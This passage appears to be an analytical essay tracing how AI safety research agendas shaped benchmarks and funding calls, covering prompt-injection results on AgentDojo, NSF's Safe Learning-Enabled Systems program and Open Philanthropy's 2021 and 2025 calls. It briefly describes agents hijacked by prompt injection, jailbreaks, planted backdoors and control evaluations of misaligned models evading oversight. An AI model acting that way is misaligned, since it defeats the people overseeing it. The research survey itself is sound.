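A correlation does not measure how much scores rise with capability. Suppose five models, in order of capability, score 20, 20.5, 21, 21.5 and 22 on a safety test out of 100. The correlation is 100%, but a much more capable model scores only two points higher. A new safety method that added 30 points would be a real advance that training a larger model could not have matched. One of the researchers accepted a similar point in a discussion under *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post about the study, and explained that the team had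 focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

The figures also describe one group of models at one time. If every leading company adopted a good defense, its most capable models would become its most robust ones, and the correlation would rise. Ren and colleagues expected this and saw it as a reason to move on to other problems. Such wide adoption would be a success for safety research, although it would make the benchmark look like a measure of general capability.

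### The evidence from agents

In AgentDojo's 2024 results, more capable models were easier to hijack, probably because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even after falling for the prompt injection. But utility under attack was strongly correlated with utility without an attack, even though attacks lowered most models' utility by 10 to 25 percentage points. A developer who reported only utility under attack could therefore improve the result by training a more capable model.

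In the 2025 competition, however, Zou and colleagues found "minimal to no consistent correlation" between the models' attack success rates and their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

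Zou and colleagues also tested models that can use more computation to reason before they answer. The extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. They concluded that extra reasoning doesn't make an agent more robust unless it is aimed at the agent's weaknesses.

In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPQA for the second competition. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31 (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the result is compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to be more robust.

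The company that trained a model seemed to matter more to its robustness than its general capabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among models from the same company, the more capable ones were more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier.

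Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences in training methods, so these comparisons are the best evidence that capability improves robustness. But a company may also give its largest or newest model more training against attacks, which would produce the same ranking even if capability contributed nothing.

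## Calls for research funding

Unlike competitions such as SafeBench, which reward finished work, grants fund research that has not been done yet, so funders have to describe in advance what they want. Through three calls for proposals between 2021 and 2025, funders awarded, or planned to award, about $75 million for work that overlapped with the four areas of the 2021 paper.

Overlap between the paper and a funding call doesn't by itself show that the paper influenced the funders. A citation, a shared author, or a statement from someone who took part would be better evidence. Similar wording is weaker evidence, because people in a small field often pick up the same phrases.

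### Open Philanthropy's call of 2021

Open Philanthropy, an American organization that advises the foundation Good Ventures on its grants, issued its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* in October 2021, about a month after "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" appeared. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million for a project lasting up to two years. The call was entirely about alignment, which it defined as building AI that surpasses the people who design it and still "robustly" tries to do what they meant it to do. It therefore treated robustness as a quality that good goals should have.

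The call had four directions, and each of them overlaps with problems that the 2021 paper placed under monitoring or alignment:

| Direction | Closest problems in the 2021 paper | Recipients named |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Proxy gaming; hidden model functionality; Black Swans | 2 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | Value learning | 7 |
| Interpretability | Hidden model functionality | 6 |
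| Truthful and honest AI | Representative outputs | 7 |

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the 2021 paper's four authors, wrote the direction on measuring risks, with input from Beth Barnes. He discussed robustness in a part on how well models generalize as they grow. He acknowledged that larger models usually did better on existing benchmarks, including ImageNet-C, and that pretraining often closed much of the remaining gap.

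He was still dissatisfied, partly because pretraining helps when the training data resembles the new conditions, and it is unrealistic to expect that for extreme or very novel situations. There were also early signs that larger models did worse on some distribution shifts. Most benchmarks scored single classifications, while he expected the largest risks to come from systems that carry out complex, coherent behavior.

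Steinhardt therefore asked for realistic tests that lie outside the pretraining data, or on which a larger model does worse. Suppose a small model is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, and a larger model is right on 95% and 50%. Someone who tested only ordinary cases would conclude that larger models are more reliable, and would miss the drop on unusual cases. The tests Steinhardt asked for focus on the failures on rare events that ordinary progress will not fix. Ren and colleagues later checked for something similar when they compared safety scores with general capabilities.

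He hardly mentioned deliberate attacks in his text. He brought up adversarial robustness once, as an example of something researchers can measure. He came closest to the topic when he asked whether small errors in reward models can lead to large losses in true reward. Gao and colleagues answered part of that question a year later, in separate work at OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $14,459,002 in awards to 24 recipients in April 2022, an average of about $600,000 each. It lists only two, David McAllester and Michael Wellman, under the research direction of measuring and forecasting risks. Robustness was one topic within that direction, so it probably received very little of the money.

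The call and the 2021 paper share an author, Steinhardt. The call's reference list includes several papers led by Hendrycks but not "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Both texts prioritize failures that should get worse as systems become more capable. Steinhardt worked on both at about the same time, so the overlap could simply reflect his thinking that autumn, and it doesn't show that the paper's division into four areas shaped the call.

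### The National Science Foundation's program

On 27 February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, announced a program called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. A learning-enabled system is one with machine learning components, such as a driverless car or a tool that helps doctors choose a treatment. The program planned to spend $20 million over two years on projects at American universities and nonprofit research organizations. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the program, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to it.

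Much of the call resembles the 2021 paper:

| Subject | 2021 paper | 2023 call |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI | Systems are "rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities" | Systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" |
| Where people use it | "increasingly deployed in high-stakes settings" | "deployed in high-stakes settings" |
| Limits of ordinary progress | The field should look "beyond just accuracy, speed, and scalability" | Safety takes "more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" |
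| Testing | Fixed tests miss events in which a system's outputs change what happens next | Testing "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" gives limited assurance |
| Rare events | Systems should withstand Black Swans and tail risks | Systems should be "robust to extreme events" |
| Monitoring | Researchers should detect anomalies and find unexpected functions in models | Researchers should monitor for "anomalous and unsafe behavior" and inspect models' internal logic |

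The first two rows come from the opening sentences of the paper's abstract and the call. Both sentences make the same three points in the same order and in nearly the same words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The other rows, except possibly the third, are weaker evidence because many safety researchers would have written something similar. "Pointwise" testing means scoring a system on one input at a time, as an image benchmark does with photographs.

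NSF asked for stronger evidence than the paper did. Applicants had to describe in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. Larger projects, with budgets between $800,001 and $1.5 million, also had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF conceded that proving safety for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible", so it also allowed guarantees based on data generated from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions.

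For example, a team might show that a delivery robot keeps at least a meter from pedestrians 99.99% of the time on dry pavement with no more than 20 people in view. The figure would help a city decide whether to allow the robot, but it doesn't apply to snow. A Black Swan is by definition outside the conditions anyone thought to list, so the call relied on monitoring, including after release, to deal with what it called "unknown unknowns", a term that also appears in the paper's appendix.

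NSF took much less from the other two areas. The call mentions systems that fail by "competently achieving unintended objectives", which the paper would call competent errors, but it doesn't cover how to represent human values. It also leaves out the paper's proposals on cyberdefense and better institutional decision-making.

### Rare events in, attackers out

The call covered only part of the robustness area. Its examples of safety included "resilience to tail-risks" and safe generalization to unfamiliar settings, but "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

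NSF did not give a reason. It already had a separate program for computer security, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, and government agencies usually try not to fund the same thing twice. The 2021 paper's view that adversarial robustness was crowded would also have been a reason, but the call does not mention that view. A lack of interest among the private partners is a poor explanation, because in the same month, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, Open Philanthropy backed a $1,433,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety, part of which went to a workshop on adversarial robustness.

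The exclusion concerned attackers but allowed methods from research on attacks. One funded project, at the University of Virginia, has "adversarial" in its title.

NSF also ruled out proposals that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. A proposal to train a larger image classifier that makes fewer mistakes on difficult photographs would presumably have broken this rule, even though the classifier would be more robust in one sense. A year later, the Center for AI Safety required SafeBench entries to separate safety from capabilities.

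Readers disagreed about how much the rule excluded. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the call, took it to exclude research with large side benefits for general capabilities. A commenter replied that it excluded only work that makes systems safer by making them more competent on standard measures. On this reading, a team could study how a model works, learn more about improving its abilities than about making it safe, and still be eligible. The commenter's reading fits the text better, because the rule is about where the gain in safety comes from and doesn't mention side effects.

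### The projects that NSF funded

In 2023 NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million in total. Three of them show how the program treated unusual conditions.

The University of Virginia's project, CRASH, looks for rare but realistic traffic situations that make existing driving software fail, then improves the software to prevent those failures from happening again. These are the two steps of adversarial training, with a search program in place of an attacker. The project is also similar to the stress tests that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed for rare events. Realism matters because an unrestricted search will find crashes that no car would face, and fixing those could make the software worse on ordinary roads.

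A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to design algorithms that recognize data unlike what a system normally receives. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls this anomaly detection and classifies it under monitoring. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, worked on power systems whose conditions change over time, using stress tests for rare or unexpected events.

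At least six of the 11 projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines, and only two are mainly about AI that generates text or other content. The call opened with systems that were growing quickly in size, which in early 2023 suggested large language models, but most of the projects had a different focus. That matches the account of researchers at a later workshop, who described autonomous systems for control and robotics as the program's catalyst.

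NSF's review of the year, *2023* (2023), cited the awards as an example of its work on "AI security", although the call had excluded security in the usual sense of protection from attackers.

Applications for a second round closed on 16 January 2024. The first round had used slightly more than half the budget, which left about $9.1 million if NSF kept to its planned total. Researchers from the program met at the University of Pennsylvania with others working on AI safety on 26 February 2025. The remark about robotics comes from that meeting.

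### Who shaped the federal call

The call lists four NSF program directors as contacts (Jie Yang, Anindya Banerjee, David Corman and Pavithra Prabhakar) but does not identify who wrote it. NSF ran the review of proposals and chose the winners, while its private partners could only observe. These roles concern the choice of projects, so they don't show who had a say in the call's wording.

The best evidence comes from Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety, which said in its review of 2023 that it had helped to initiate and advise a $20 million NSF fund for AI safety. According to the forum post, the call came "after a year of negotiation" and Open Philanthropy's support had been essential. If the talks did last a year, they began in early 2022, a few months after the paper came out.

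The Center has an interest in presenting its role favorably, and "advise" could mean anything from attending one meeting to writing a draft. Still, its account and the matching opening sentences together make it likely that language from the paper reached the call through people connected with the Center. They do not show that anyone at NSF adopted the four areas as a plan, and the call's exclusion of attackers suggests that NSF did not. The robotics explanation could also be true, since an agency may want a program for one reason and take its wording from someone else.

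### *Ten Hard Problems* and the four areas

The clearest case of influence is a literature review, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024). It examines a list of problems that Eric Schmidt and James Manyika wrote for AI2050, a $125 million research funding program from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The list sets out what people will need to have solved by 2050 if AI is to benefit society. A Schmidt fund helped pay for the review, and Schmidt Sciences later paid for SafeBench.

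The second item covers safety, security and robustness. Leech and colleagues write that the main approaches to it include "systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment". The labels in the 2021 paper's Swiss cheese figure are in the same order, and the review reproduces an adapted version of the figure, with permission and a citation.

They kept the paper's names for the areas but moved some topics between them. Alignment has its own item on the list, so the second item covers only the other three areas. They describe the second item as being about harm from incompetent systems, and alignment as being about making competent systems do what people want, so an agent that skillfully runs past the coin falls under alignment. But they also write that alignment can be seen as a kind of robustness problem, because a system has to carry its goals over to new situations, and they cite the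 2021 paper for this too. They discuss calibration, which the paper placed under monitoring, in their paragraph on robustness.

An appendix to the review, like NSF, distinguishes accidents from attacks. According to the appendix, the environment in an attack adapts to the defender's actions, so bad outcomes become much more likely than they would be by chance. It illustrates the benefit of redundancy with a car that has two stop sign detectors, each of which misses one sign in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same sign once in a million. In practice, different networks often make the same mistakes, so both miss the same sign much more often than that.

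Leech and colleagues also point out that the layers in the Swiss cheese model can conflict. Simple models that people can understand are easier to check, but also easier for an attacker to study and exploit. Progress in monitoring could therefore weaken robustness to attack, which the Swiss cheese model misses because it treats the layers as independent.

The citation and the permission show that the review used the paper's division into four areas to explain one of AI2050's problems. The division's effect on grants is less certain. Schmidt and Manyika's list does not follow the four areas, and there is no sign that the division determined which projects the program funded.

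### Open Philanthropy's call of 2025

NSF had excluded attackers, but Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed adversarial machine learning first among its five clusters of research areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on the 21 areas in these clusters.

The order may not mean much, because Open Philanthropy warned that its choice of topics was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". But it also marked its favorite topics, so its priorities are easier to read than those behind the order of the 2021 paper. Four of the eight favorites are in the adversarial cluster:

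| Topic | What Open Philanthropy wanted | Favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | New ways to find inputs that make an agent competently do what its developers tried to prevent | Yes |
| Control evaluations | Tests of whether misaligned models could get around the systems that restrict and monitor them | Yes |
| Backdoors and other stress tests | Attempts to plant bad behavior in a model and see whether standard methods find or remove it | Yes |
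| Alternatives to adversarial training | Methods that might work where adversarial training has failed | Yes |
| Robust unlearning | Ways to erase dangerous knowledge, for example about virology, from a model's weights | No |

In most of this work, one team tries to make a system follow a specification very reliably, and another looks for cases in which it doesn't. The attacking team often plays the role of the model. Control evaluations, for instance, test what a model would do if it were trying to escape oversight. The attackers in the 2021 paper were mainly people, although its discussion of proxy gaming also treated optimization as a kind of attack. The paper had classed backdoors under monitoring, but they were now classed under adversarial machine learning.

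The entry on jailbreaks also connects the two robustness problems, because Open Philanthropy was especially interested in harmful inputs that might arise during ordinary use, without an attacker.

According to the call, adversarial training, the standard defense, and the other leading methods had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. One suggested alternative was latent adversarial training, which adds the disturbance δ from the adversarial training formula to the network's internal state instead of its input. This avoids the difficulty of making small changes to words, which Rando and colleagues described, but nobody knows which internal disturbances correspond to text that a person could type. Another suggestion was circuit breaking, which trains a network to disrupt its own internal processing when it heads toward harmful output. Hendrycks was among the researchers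 who introduced that method in 2024.

Rare events also appear in a different cluster, again as one of Open Philanthropy's eight favorites. Open Philanthropy wanted methods for estimating how often a model will misbehave when the behavior is too rare for random testing to find. Behavior that occurs once in ten million inputs would probably not show up in a random test of five million, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million requests daily.

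The proposed way around this is to look inside the model. Suppose the dangerous output appears only when some internal quantity passes a threshold, and that quantity follows a bell curve across ordinary inputs. Testers could estimate the curve from 1,000 inputs. If the threshold were 5.2 standard deviations above the average, they could calculate that the chance of passing it is about one in ten million without ever seeing it happen. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the bell curve holds far from the average, where real quantities often stop following one and where 1,000 ordinary inputs provide little evidence.

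This lets researchers work on part of the problem that the 2021 paper called Black Swans and tail risks. It applies to known kinds of bad output whose frequency is unknown, so it would not help with events nobody has thought of.

In describing its motives, the call cites the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which Steinhardt and Schulman helped write, and it lists SafeBench among other funders. This suggests that its writers knew the field around the 2021 paper, but the call's five clusters do not follow that paper's four areas. The call is better evidence that interest in adversarial work had grown with language models than that the four areas were still guiding funders.

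Applications closed on 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. Its new website still hosts the call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which uses the old name.

NSF has since taken up the subject it left out in 2023. On 1 June 2026, it and DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced AI Forge, a forum for university research on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness for national security. Griffin (2026), writing for the grant-search company Granted AI, reported that the agencies had published 15 research challenges in these three areas and expected to make several grants a year of about $750,000 to $3 million each. The inclusion of adversarial robustness is not evidence that the agencies were following the 2021 paper, because a national security program has an obvious reason to consider attackers and "adversarial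 robustness" was the usual name for the subject by 2026.
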